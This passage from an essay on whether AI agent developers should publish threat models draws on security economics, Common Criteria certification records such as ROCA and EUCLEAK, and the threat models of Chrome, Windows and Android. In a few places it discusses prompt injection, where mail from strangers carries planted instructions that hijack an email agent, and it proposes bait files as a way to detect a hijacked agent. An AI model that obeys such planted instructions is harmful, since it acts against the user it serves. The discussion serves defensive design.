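$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\times\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

Anderson's equivalence result assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random and that developers fix them at once. He did not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. In a fuller version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he compares the result to a theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile-phone spectrum raised very different sums, and the theorem helps economists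 find out why.

Vendors often fix flaws late. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time somebody reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor's departments spent all nine months arguing over blame. Such delays make disclosure more dangerous in the short run, but Anderson thought vendors might do very little without the threat of it.

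Bugs may also be related, so that finding one helps people find others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in the design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the discovery of the flaws, and meanwhile banks had come to rely on the processors.

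Attackers can also have an advantage whether or not the design is open. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, and finding any one of them takes about 1,000 hours on average. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding that bug first.

The assumption that fails most clearly for agents is that developers remove each weakness once someone finds it. Some prompt injections will keep working even after developers know about them. Openness then speeds up attackers, while defenders benefit only as far as they can restrict permissions or add checks. This is a strong argument for withholding the wordings that get past a filter, but a weaker one for withholding a list of threats, which saves attackers much less time.

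The smartcard market, one of Anderson's examples, also resembles the agent market. One firm designs the chip, others supply the operating system and the cryptography, and each tries to pass liability to the rest. He argues that obscure designs make this easier. When an agent combines one company's model, another's software and several MCP servers, its makers have the same opportunity to pass liability to each other.

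### Game theory for and against obscurity

Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) makes a theoretical case for hiding a design. Pavlovic describes Kerckhoffs as treating security like a card game in which players hide their cards but know how the others play. He thinks security is closer to a game between strangers, in which a player gains by studying the opponent's habits and disguising their own. He objects that standard definitions of security let the attacker query the system without limit but never let the system query the attacker.

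He illustrates this with a game in which two players push against each other's borders. A defender who only repairs the wall loses ground, because the attacker can see where it is weakest. A defender who gives up a little territory to lure the attacker in can observe the attacker's next moves, and wins in the long run if they started with enough territory. For an email agent, the bait could be a fake file of passwords that no legitimate task would open. If the agent tries to open the file, the developer knows that someone has hijacked the agent. The developer can reveal that such traps exist without ruining them, as long as it keeps secret which files are the bait.

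Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and its attacker takes every bait. He warns that profiling attackers produces false alarms. He also proposes building systems against which an attack is easy to run but very hard to invent. For this proposal, he assumes that attackers can read the system's code, because reverse engineering is usually easy. So even this theory mainly supports hiding traps and detection methods, and gives a developer little reason to hide which threats the product addresses.

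Park and Park use game theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose examining a closed system takes $10,000 worth of work, while examining an open one costs nothing. A criminal who expects to make $50,000 from a flaw will do the work, but a researcher who expects a $5,000 reward won't. So fewer people examine the closed system than the open one, and a larger share of them are criminals.

Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, and criminals gain more than researchers from finding a flaw, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. They estimated how many hackers are enough, assuming a fifth are malicious. When criminals gained on average at least a third more than researchers, an expected 63 hackers sufficed in every setting they tried. When criminals gained only about 5% more, the bound rose as high as 4,303, though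 Park and Park describe these bounds as very conservative.

Two assumptions limit what this proves about threat models. The first is that examining an open system costs at least some researchers nothing, whereas a published threat model only lowers the cost. In the paper, "openness" also includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, which a developer could do without publishing anything. The second assumption is that a researcher's discovery leads to a fix, which again is doubtful for prompt injection. The result is most useful as a reply to the idea that secrecy discourages everyone equally.

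### Vulnerability disclosure and attack rates

Most of the data on whether publication encourages attacks concerns vulnerabilities. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks spiked when a vendor released a patch for a previously unknown vulnerability, then gradually declined. When the vulnerability was already public, a patch reduced attacks. A likely reason for the spike is that attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch before many users have installed it.

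Economists disagree about disclosing software vulnerabilities. According to Anderson, Eric Rescorla examined databases of bugs and found that discovering vulnerabilities reduced the number remaining very slowly. Rescorla argued that disclosing and fixing a flaw might even do net harm, since patched software becomes hardly any safer while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack. Arora, Telang and Xu argued that either disclosure should come sooner or vendors should face more liability.

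These findings do not carry over directly to threat models, because a vulnerability report gives an attacker much more information than a threat model does. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the scheduling software Cal.com that let an attacker take over another user's account by supplying that user's email address during a session update. The entry is nearly a set of instructions, and it stayed useful to attackers until each operator installed the fixed version. A threat model of the same software might have listed account takeover as a threat and described how the server checks a user's identity. That description would have been wrong, but a reader would still have had to discover the error. It might have helped a careful attacker work out where to look, though it would have helped a careful researcher in the same way.

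### AI bug finding and the case for closed code

Cal.com was at the centre of a dispute in 2026 about whether AI has made openness too dangerous. After five years as an open-source company, it closed its main code in April, as FOSS Force (2026) reported, though it left a separate version, Cal.diy, open to hobbyists. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, by co-founder Bailey Pumfleet, gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet argues that finding a flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI scan public code systematically, which makes open source like handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He cites an AI that found a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, part of an operating system known for its security, and produced working exploits within hours. He also complains that different AI scanners find different flaws, so a company can't tell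 when its code is clean. He went further on LinkedIn, declaring that "open source is dead", according to FOSS Force.

Critics replied that defenders have the same tools. A MalwareTips forum thread, *Cal.com Goes Close Source*, quotes the argument that a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and permanently deny it to attackers, and that defenders can share the cost of searching. It also quotes a post from Discourse, a forum software maker that decided to stay open. A reader of FOSS Force added that AI is getting better at reconstructing source code from finished programs, so closed code may not stay closed. The point holds for software that people install, but not for code that never leaves the company's servers.

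The critics' argument depends on how quickly developers can fix the flaws AI finds. apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, introducing a conversation with Cal.com's chief executive, expects code review to become the bottleneck and AI to help with that too. Park and Park describe a growing backlog of unpatched flaws. They think AI may strengthen their case against obscurity, for example by making exploitation cheaper and so more attractive to criminals. But their model leaves out what happens after a flaw is discovered. If a fix takes months, a flaw that a researcher finds first may still be there when a criminal finds it, and hiding the code could give the developer more time to fix it. Pumfleet's decision is therefore defensible for a company that can't fix flaws as fast as its own scanners find them, though it also gives up the help of outsiders who might have found flaws.

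The same reasoning does not extend to threat models, because an AI scanner can search source code line by line for mistakes, but a threat model contains no code. A threat model could still help an AI choose where to begin. On the other hand, AI makes probing easier, so facts about an agent's behaviour will be harder to keep secret even if the developer doesn't publish them.

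## The record of Common Criteria security targets

For about 25 years, makers of smartcards, routers and operating systems have published security targets, which resemble formal threat models, because Common Criteria certification requires it. Common Criteria is the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, which merged earlier American, Canadian and European criteria. Customers, researchers and attackers have all had time to use these documents, so the record is a useful check on the theories about secrecy.

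### Who evaluates what

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three roles in certification. The vendor writes the security target and gathers evidence that the product meets it. A private laboratory checks the product against the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A third body oversees the laboratories and keeps them consistent. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the laboratory has a reason to pass products that should fail, because the vendor pays it. Countries recognise each other's certificates. As of March 2021, 17 nations issued certificates and another 14 accepted them, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022).

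A certificate usually carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, but not what it checked for. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A developer could earn a high level for a program that reliably paints it red. To interpret the level, the buyer has to read the security target, or the protection profile if there is one. A protection profile is a template of security requirements for one class of product, such as operating systems, and vendors can write their security targets to match it.

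### Inside a security target

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's two-page procedure *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) specifies, part by part, what a vendor may remove from a security target before publication.

| Part | What it contains | What the vendor may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The product's name and version | Nothing, as a rule |
| Product description | What the product does and where its boundary lies | Proprietary details of the design |
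| Security environment | Threats, organisational policies and assumptions | Nothing |
| Objectives | What the product and its surroundings must achieve | Nothing |
| Requirements | What the product must do, and how the laboratory will check it | Proprietary notes, but no requirement |
| Summary | How the product meets the requirements | Proprietary details, but no security function |
| Rationale | Why the parts fit together | Proprietary information |

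NXP Semiconductors' *JCOP 5.1 Security Target Lite* (2019) is a 155-page public security target for a secure chip and its software. The product description states that phones can use the chip for payments and tickets, and that the hardware has sensors to detect physical manipulation. It also states that one part of the product, the eUICC domain (an embedded SIM), is "not in scope of this evaluation", so a phone maker that relies on the embedded SIM knows that this certificate doesn't cover it.

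The threats come next, along with organisational policies. These policies are rules the product must support whatever the threats are, such as a company's requirement to keep audit logs. The assumptions are conditions the customer has to meet. The Controlled Access Protection Profile, the template Microsoft followed for Windows 2000, shows how threats and assumptions limit what a certificate covers. It covered "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security" and assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community".

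The vendor divides the objectives between the product and its environment, then translates them into functional requirements, which describe what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which describe the evidence and testing. In the summary, the vendor explains which features meet each requirement.

The procedure calls the edited version an "ST-lite". It must represent the full target faithfully and keep everything a reader needs to understand the product's security and the scope of the evaluation. The laboratory evaluates the full target, then the laboratory or the certification body checks the ST-lite against it. When an agent developer publishes a threat model alone, nobody does an equivalent check, so readers have to trust that the developer removed only what it says it removed.

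The European Union has since based its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the scheme, with rules on sanitising security targets for publication and managing patches. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU: Updates on ICT product series certification* (2025), the scheme covers products such as chips, smartcards and routers, and a draft amendment dealt with certifying whole product series and keeping certificates valid as products change. The rules on EUR-Lex (2025) allow products certified under the scheme's current standards to follow protection profiles written for older standards until the end of 2027. The sec-certs website links to the published security targets for two EUCC certificates that NXP received in January 2026.

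### The assumption behind the Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate, which it "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Because the protection profile assumed friendly users, Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, advised customers not to connect the system to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone they didn't fully trust. He thought the certificate confirmed what critics had long argued about Windows security. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect.

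His translation was blunt, but the text supports much of it. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes another passage, which limits the profile to networks that operate entirely under the same constraints and a single management. The internet doesn't meet those conditions. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people who cited Shapiro often misunderstood what a certificate shows about security. That is a fair warning about the slogan, but it doesn't refute the point about the assumption.

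Shapiro's critique relied only on the kind of text that vendors must keep in a public security target. This counts against Mavaddat's expectation that redaction usually leaves a threat model empty. Attackers also learned nothing useful from the critique, since they already knew that Windows machines on the internet shared a network with hostile machines.

The episode also shows how unclear such documents can be. The same profile describes its environment as having "a moderate level of risk", and in a follow-up message Shapiro called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. A buyer who stopped at that phrase would have missed that the profile excluded determined attackers. Most customers probably learned about the assumption from critics, if at all. The developer of an email agent that relies on a similar assumption could state it plainly, as in "we assume that nobody sends you malicious mail",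 though few developers would want to publish that.

### Tracing vulnerable components

Janovsky and colleagues have made the most systematic use of the published documents. Their program, sec-certs, collected the records of 5,356 certificates from the scheme's website, 1,631 of them active, and converted 10,712 documents into text. It searched the text with 472 patterns for details such as certificate numbers, encryption algorithms and library versions. If a smartcard's documents cited its chip's certificate, the program linked the two. It also matched products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers checked samples of 100 certificates by hand and found that the program had assigned the right certificate number in 99% of cases and that 89% of its product matches were correct.

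The program matched 362 certified products, about 7%, with at least one known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.28, but not clearly fewer of them (−0.02). The researchers left smartcards out of this analysis because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The figures can't show whether publishing a target makes a product safer, because the scheme requires a target for every product in the sample, which leaves no comparison group.

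The links between certificates are more useful for that question because they show what readers can do with the documents. Janovsky and colleagues revisited four well-known flaws in security chips and looked for other certified products that might share them.

| Flaw | Certificates found without sec-certs | Certificates found with sec-certs |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 32, by searching for the library version | 16 linked to the flaw, and 119 that cite them |
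| TPM-Fail | 1 | 6 with matching firmware |
| Minerva | 2 | 32 more that cite the vulnerable firmware |
| Titan | 11 | 15 more that cite the vulnerable library |

A citation is a reason to check a product, not proof that it is vulnerable. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which made the search easier. Still, the search with sec-certs took 15 minutes, while the discoverers of the Titan flaw had spent between half a day and a day looking for similar products by hand.

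ROCA, a flaw in encryption chips made by the German company Infineon, shows why tracing matters. In June 2017 an official notice to all EU members named two affected card products. Estonia's government did not learn that its identity cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online. The citations from the two named products lead to more than a hundred certificates, but not to the one for Estonia's cards, which used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. To find it, an expert would have had to realise that the products shared the library and search for its version number.

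In the Minerva case, a security target also helped to explain the cause. The target for a chip's cryptographic toolbox described a secure set of functions and a fast set that lacked protection against certain measurements. The maker of a smartcard built on that chip had probably used the fast set by mistake. Integrators of agents need the same sort of information. If an agent has two ways of sending mail, and only one asks the user first, a company that builds on the agent has to know which one that is. The Minerva case also suggests that integrators may not act on such information even when it is published.

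### What stayed secret in ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two serious flaws in Infineon chips survived certification for years. Nemec, Sys and colleagues described ROCA in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* in 2017. An RSA encryption key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else should be able to guess. To find primes quickly on a small chip, Infineon's library built them with a formula:

$$p = k\cdot M + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

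*M* is fixed and known for each key length, so only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime should have close to 256 bits of randomness, but *k* and *a* together supply only 99. The researchers combined this structure with a known method for calculating the rest of a prime from partial information. They could then break a 2048-bit key, the most common length, in at most 100 years on a single processor core, and an attacker can divide that work among thousands of cores. They estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

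Infineon had kept the library's code secret, including this formula. Nemec and colleagues worked out the formula solely from keys the devices had generated. They concluded that secrecy had delayed the discovery and so increased the number of vulnerable devices in use. They also criticised the certification process for giving extra credit to products whose implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. It's unclear whether the laboratories could see the source code. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification, whereas Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, writes that laboratories have access to the source code.

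Roche found the second flaw in the part of Infineon's library that produces digital signatures. The duration of one step in the calculation varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker who held a probe next to the chip for a few minutes could record these variations and later calculate the key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. His equipment cost about €40,000, most of it for one oscilloscope, but he was confident that a set costing about €10,000 would have been enough. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications. Infineon has developed a patch, but most chips already in use can't receive it. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still considers it safer to use an affected device than to use none, because the attack requires physical access and a lot of skill.

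Here the secrets were the library's source code and the way it disguised the vulnerable step. Roche reconstructed both from electromagnetic measurements over two years, with long pauses.

Neither flaw is much evidence for or against publishing threat models. NXP's target states that its chip resists leakage through side channels, but readers can't tell from that statement whether the code works. Finding these flaws earlier would have required access to the implementation, which goes beyond publishing a threat model. Even open code might not have been enough, since the 27-year-old flaw Pumfleet cites was in code anyone could read.

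### Whether the documents helped attackers

Researchers who attacked certified chips have used the published documents. *A Side Journey to Titan*, by Roche, Lomne and colleagues, describes an attack on a Google login key. Such devices never reveal their private keys, so the researchers needed a similar chip on which they could set the private key themselves and practise. They studied a data sheet, and public certification reports helped them identify NXP smartcards from the same chip family.

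For EUCLEAK, Roche found the exact version of the YubiKey's chip and library in a security target published under CSPN, a separate French certification scheme. He later used Common Criteria reports to work out which other Infineon products probably shared the flaw.

How much effort the security target saved him is debatable. Photographs of opened YubiKeys had already revealed the chip family. The practice card he bought was cheap and easy to find, and it contained different versions of the chip and the library, which he assumed were close enough. The certification reports may have saved more work in the Titan attack, where finding a suitable practice card was essential.

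These researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers. None of the studies describes a criminal attack that drew on a published security target, but that doesn't show that none occurred, because criminals rarely explain how they prepared an attack and the studies weren't looking for such cases.

Information about components and versions helped the researchers, but the lists of threats and assumptions seem to have been of little use to them. The same component information would have helped Estonia find its vulnerable cards. In Swire's terms, it greatly helps both attackers and defenders.

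The case for disclosure is probably stronger for agents than for chips, because attackers can practise on the agent itself and have less need for a substitute. However, an attacker who knows which language model an agent uses could rehearse on the same model elsewhere, where the agent's developer can't see the attempts. Disclosing the model version also helps customers, who can then check whether a newly reported weakness affects them.

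### Narrow targets and outdated certificates

Vendors can make certification easier by narrowing what is evaluated. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose certification report states that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The evaluation treated the camera's network connection as trusted, so the laboratory probably didn't test it. Publication let outsiders notice this assumption but didn't prevent it. The researchers call the evidence for deliberate narrowing anecdotal.

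Similar decisions can be hidden when a vendor updates a certified product. If the change is small, the vendor can publish a short maintenance report instead of repeating the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such reports for products with known vulnerabilities. In several, a vulnerability was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, and the reasons were left in an analysis that the public can't read. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the certificate was issued. The researchers recommend publishing the analyses, with a list of the vulnerabilities considered and the reason for each exclusion.

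There is no good count of how many buyers read security targets. The length of NXP's suggests that few read them from beginning to end. Janovsky and colleagues write that the system appears complex and opaque to many people. The documents are also hard to process automatically, and sec-certs needed 25 patterns just to recognise certificate numbers in the formats of 17 national schemes. Agent developers could avoid this problem by agreeing early on a common format for facts such as the model version, the agent's permissions and the actions that need confirmation.

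Certification takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of that time and money must go to the evaluation and the evidence it requires, because removing trade secrets from a finished security target takes little work by comparison. The expense is a reason not to require a full evaluation of every agent, but it doesn't show that publishing a threat model would be expensive.

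Speed is a harder problem. A certificate applies to one fixed configuration. For products that combine several certified parts, German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest part every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). Anthropic updated its Fable 5 model twice in five months of 2026. At that rate, a model would get about seven updates in 18 months. An agent's developer may also change its tools and instructions every few weeks. By the time a laboratory finished an evaluation, customers would probably be using a different version.

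The threats and assumptions change more slowly. An email agent still has to read mail from strangers after its model changes, and it still matters whether the agent can reply without asking. The sanitising rules also forbid vendors to remove the threats and assumptions. A developer could keep them in a stable document and revise it whenever the agent gains a tool, a permission or a new source of untrusted text. Test results could go in a separate, dated record for each model version.

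Common Criteria's distinction between minor and major changes is less helpful. In ordinary software, a change that doesn't affect permissions or security functions may well be minor, but a model update can leave every permission unchanged and still make the agent easier to hijack. The developer therefore has to repeat the prompt-injection tests before calling the update minor.

A shared template for email agents, similar to a protection profile, could make it harder for developers to leave out the main threat, for example by requiring every threat model to cover mail from strangers. But the Windows 2000 case shows that the template has to be demanding, because the standard profile Microsoft met left out determined attackers.

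## The record of browsers and operating systems

The makers of Chrome, Windows and Android routinely use their published threat models to decide which reported flaws to fix, whereas a laboratory evaluates a security target once, for a certificate. This routine use makes the threat models a closer precedent for agents, because outsiders can compare what a developer promised with what it did about a particular report. Chromium and Microsoft publish rules about which reports count as security flaws, while Android's model is an academic paper, with separate rules for rating flaws.

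### Chrome and attackers who are already logged in

The *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes from Chrome's threat model attackers who have logged in to the computer as the user or can run programs with the user's permissions. Such an attacker can replace Chrome's files and so remove any check that Chrome makes. The FAQ treats malware on the user's computer the same way, even when someone else controls it remotely. It also recommends protections that do help, such as encrypting the disk, locking the screen and giving each person a separate account.

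Some of the exclusions matter to corporate buyers. A company can set policies in Chrome that restrict its employees, but the Chromium project generally doesn't treat bypassing them as a security flaw, except on ChromeOS, where the browser has more control over the machine. A company that needs to restrict its staff therefore can't rely on the policies alone.

When somebody reports a local attack, a Chromium developer can close the report with a link to the FAQ. Island, a company that sells a browser for businesses, complained about this in *The Chromium Security Paradox*. It searched Chromium's public bug tracker for the link and listed the reports that developers had answered this way. Publishing the rule did not end the disagreement, but it let a critic find the rejected reports and argue from them. Cursor's customers could not do this when its developers called Mazurek's report out of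 scope. Microsoft's Edge browser also uses Chromium's code, and its team wrote *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* to explain why commonly reported local attacks earn no reward.

Reports that fall within the model receive a severity rating. Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, a flaw that lets a web page read any file on the computer is critical, and the developers aim to get a fix to all users in under 30 days. The target is 60 days for a high-severity flaw and at most seven days for any flaw that attackers are already using. Chromium doesn't guarantee these times, but outsiders can check whether it meets them.

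A public threat model also saves work. Chromium now receives long AI-written reports that describe no real flaw, and it asks people to confirm that an issue is within its threat model before they submit it, which they can do only because the model is public.

Developers can also change what their threat models exclude. Chromium's developers used to exclude fingerprinting (recognising a browser by its technical details) from theirs. In August 2019 they included it, as a privacy problem rather than a security vulnerability. They marked and dated the change, so a researcher can tell which rule applied when.

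### Promises and extra defences in Windows

Microsoft released a draft of the *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* in June 2018 and the final version that September, so that researchers and customers would know how it decides which flaws to fix (Microsoft, 2018). The company asks whether a flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise it considers a fix for the next version of Windows.

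| Part of Windows | What it is meant to prevent | What Microsoft intends if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary between users | One user reading another's data without permission | An update or guidance, if the flaw is severe enough |
| The step from administrator to kernel (the core of the system) | Nothing, because administrators already control the machine | No update by default |
| User Account Control | System-wide changes without an administrator's consent | No update by default |

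User Account Control is the permission prompt that Windows shows before a program changes the system. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth, meaning a feature that makes attacks harder despite known limitations, though many people would take it for a firm barrier.

The distinction between boundaries and extra defences suits agents well. Rules that ordinary code enforces could be boundaries, and the model's trained habits would be extra defences. If a developer only lists its protections, a buyer can't tell which ones the developer would treat as broken if somebody got past them.

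Excluding one protection can also exclude the features that depend on it. Shielded Virtual Machines are supposed to protect a customer's data from a malicious administrator of the computers they run on. This protection depends on the administrator being unable to compromise the kernel. Microsoft does not promise to prevent that, so by default it doesn't promise to fix flaws in Shielded Virtual Machines either. A customer who read only a description of the feature would probably miss this. Similarly, a developer might promise that an agent will keep its notes private when that privacy depends on a connected tool the developer has declared out of scope.

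Microsoft added the administrator exclusion four months after the first edition, in a list of components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Because Microsoft wrote the list, it settles arguments over individual reports in Microsoft's favour. Nothing counts as a boundary unless the company names it as one, and the company reserves the right to depart from the criteria at any time. Customers still learn useful things from the document. In the same revision, Microsoft warned that Windows Server Containers, which let several workloads share one kernel, should not be used to separate customers who might attack each other. Microsoft directs those customers to a more strongly isolated kind of container.

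### Android's exceptions

Mayrhofer and colleagues first released *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* in 2019 and have revised it since. One of the model's five rules is that an app does not automatically have all the rights of its user. Apps on traditional desktop systems do have those rights, so malware can encrypt the user's files without breaking any security rule. AI agents that act with the user's full permissions have the same access as those desktop apps.

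The model excludes devices whose owners have removed Android's restrictions. It also excludes an attacker who replaces an app while the user is first downloading it. Android trusts the developer's signing key from the first installation onward, so it can detect only later substitutions. Someone who installs apps from outside a store needs another way to check the first copy.

The Android Open Source Project's *Security updates and resources* lists severity levels for triage and reasons for lowering them. A way past the lock screen is normally a high-severity flaw. If it requires access to the phone's internal parts while the phone is on and its owner has already unlocked it once, the rating falls by two levels, to low. A local attack that works only after someone has unlocked the software that starts the phone is rated low at most. Researchers can use these rules to see in advance how much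 an attacker's starting position will affect a rating.

Mayrhofer and colleagues also list places where Android departs from its own rules, partly so that researchers can look for more. One was that any app could find out which other apps were on the phone. Some apps need this to work together, but the list can reveal private facts about the user, and malware had abused it. Android 11 restricted this access with a special permission. *Permission Granted?* (2026) reports that this protection fails in practice. The developers hoped publication would encourage such findings, although researchers might well have studied the permission anyway.

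A larger dispute concerns another of the five rules, the one calling for an open ecosystem. Google (2025) announced it would verify the identity of Android developers, including those who distribute apps only outside its Play store, and cited support from Brazil's banking federation, among others. F-Droid, a non-profit store for open-source apps, warned that the requirement could shut it down, as Ticong (2025) reported in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*. The published model gives critics a stated rule to cite against the new policy, but it did not cause the dispute and can't settle it, because the two sides disagree about how much openness to give up for safety.

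### AI services that invite inspection

Meta has published a threat model for Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages in what Meta calls "a confidential and secure environment". Apple has described the threats to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests from its devices, and invited researchers to inspect the system. Kohnfelder and Shostack think publishing helped Meta commercially by showing its investment in privacy and explaining tradeoffs that might otherwise have looked insecure. This is plausible, since people have good reason to be suspicious of a company that offers to process their private messages.

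These services show that large companies will publish threat models for AI products. They are a limited precedent for agents because their main promise is to keep users' data from the company that runs the servers. An email agent could keep data from that company and still obey an instruction that a stranger planted in a message. The services are also too new to have a triage record like that of Chrome or Windows.

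### The assumption that Spectre broke

Chrome displays web pages in renderer processes, which the operating system keeps apart from each other. Until 2018, however, pages from different sites could share a process. A frame or pop-up from another site typically ran in the same process as the page that had opened it (Google, 2018). Inside the process, Chrome relied on its own checks to stop one site from reading another's data. The assumption was that these checks would be enough if Chrome's programmers got them right.

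That assumption became untenable in January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker's program can trigger a wrong guess that reads forbidden data, then infer the data by timing later reads. A malicious page could in principle use this to steal cookies or passwords from another site's frame, even if every check in Chrome was correct.

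Chromium's developers responded publicly with the *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, of which an early version carries the date May 29, 2018. They now assumed that any script could read everything in its own process. They considered several defences:

- **Removing the vulnerable code patterns.** This would buy time, but a program as large as a browser probably contains too many of them to find, and some of the fixes would slow it down badly.
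- **Making clocks less precise.** The attack has to measure time, so Chrome temporarily removed or blurred some of the clocks available to web pages. But the web has many direct and indirect ways to measure time, even coarse ones can be enough, and legitimate applications need precise ones.
- **Site Isolation.** Chrome would put each site's documents in processes of their own, so that another site's data would not be there to steal.

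Google chose Site Isolation as Chrome's main defence against Spectre. It had already been working on the feature for several years, but Spectre made the change hard to postpone despite the extra memory it required. Chrome 67, released at the end of May 2018, turned it on for 99% of desktop users, according to Security Boulevard's *CPU Speculative Execution Hits Again with 2 New Spectre Variants* (2018). Google left it off for the remaining 1% to monitor and improve performance. By a conservative estimate, the change increased Chrome's memory use by about 10%. The increase was larger on many Android phones, which did not get Site Isolation at that point.

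The developers also described what Site Isolation would not fix. Two subdomains of one site could still share a process, so an attacker who took over a neglected subdomain might reach data from the others. Images, scripts and some other files could still enter another site's process. A single process handled graphics for every site. Chrome could not stop an attacker who found a way to read from one process into another, so the developers left that threat to the makers of processors and operating systems.

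This is much more detail about residual risk than opponents of publishing would like, and Chromium released it while many users still lacked the main defence. The information also helped website operators, who learned that Chrome could block more of these thefts if they labelled their files correctly. According to PortSwigger, Google later urged web developers to isolate their own sites more strongly, because there was no easy way to fix Spectre completely. Shostack's *Understanding Google's Post-Spectre threat model* highlights the developers' warning that the problem may extend beyond browsers to any program that runs code from several sources and tries to separate them within one memory space.

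Publishing the threat model helped after the bad assumption came to light, because outsiders could see what had changed and hold Chromium to the new rule. Publication did not expose the assumption, since the flaw was in processors, and a private threat model would have failed just as badly. Chromium now rates Site Isolation bypasses as high-severity flaws. *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* extends the model to cover an attacker who has completely taken over a renderer process, a stronger attacker than Spectre requires.

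The *Re-Think* was not kept fully up to date, however. The April 2021 version covers newer defences but still describes turning on Site Isolation for desktop users as a plan for mid-2018. If a team with Google's resources leaves outdated text in place, a small agent developer will probably do so too. Dating each statement, not just the whole document, would limit the confusion.

Training an agent's model to ignore planted instructions is like relying on checks inside a shared process. Chromium instead kept sensitive data away from untrusted code. An agent's developer can partly do the same, for example by having a model without mailbox access summarise web pages. Full separation would have greater drawbacks for an agent than it had for Chrome, though, because an agent often needs the user's files to answer a stranger's email.

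### W3C's guide for web specifications

Chrome was vulnerable to Spectre because it depended on processors that its developers did not control. This would count as a dependency threat under W3C's guide of June 2026. The guide lists three other kinds for writers of web specifications to consider: threats that the specification is meant to address, threats left to the programmers who implement it, and external threats that it can't resolve but that those programmers should know about. For an agent, the most important dependency is often a language model from another company.

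Under the guide, authors start the threat model alongside the specification and must complete a version before the formal security review. They publish it to find out whether they have done a good job, then revise it as comments and new attacks arrive. They can accept a threat they don't know how to solve, as long as they tell implementers. The guide's authority is still limited because it is a draft that neither W3C nor its members have endorsed.

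Its editors think the chance that attackers will read a threat model and change their behaviour is "modest at best", and quote the slogan that attackers "simply ignore your threat model". They give no data, and the slogan is too strong, because the researchers who broke Google's login key used certification reports to find a chip to practise on. A better argument is that a web specification is already public, so its threat model reveals little that a capable attacker couldn't work out. That argument is weaker for an agent whose design is private.

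### Which conditions agent developers share

The rules for Chrome, Windows and Android have been public for years, and there is no well-known case of a serious attack that depended on them. Attackers do exploit the areas that the rules exclude. For example, malware in a desktop user's account can copy the tokens that keep the user logged in to websites. But attackers hardly needed Chromium's rules to learn that a program with the user's permissions can read the user's files. If the rules saved attackers a little time, that would be difficult to detect.

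Nobody has compared the browsers and operating systems that have published threat models with similar products whose makers kept theirs private. The companies that publish them also have unusually large security teams. If their products have become safer, the cause may be fast updates and paid bug reports.

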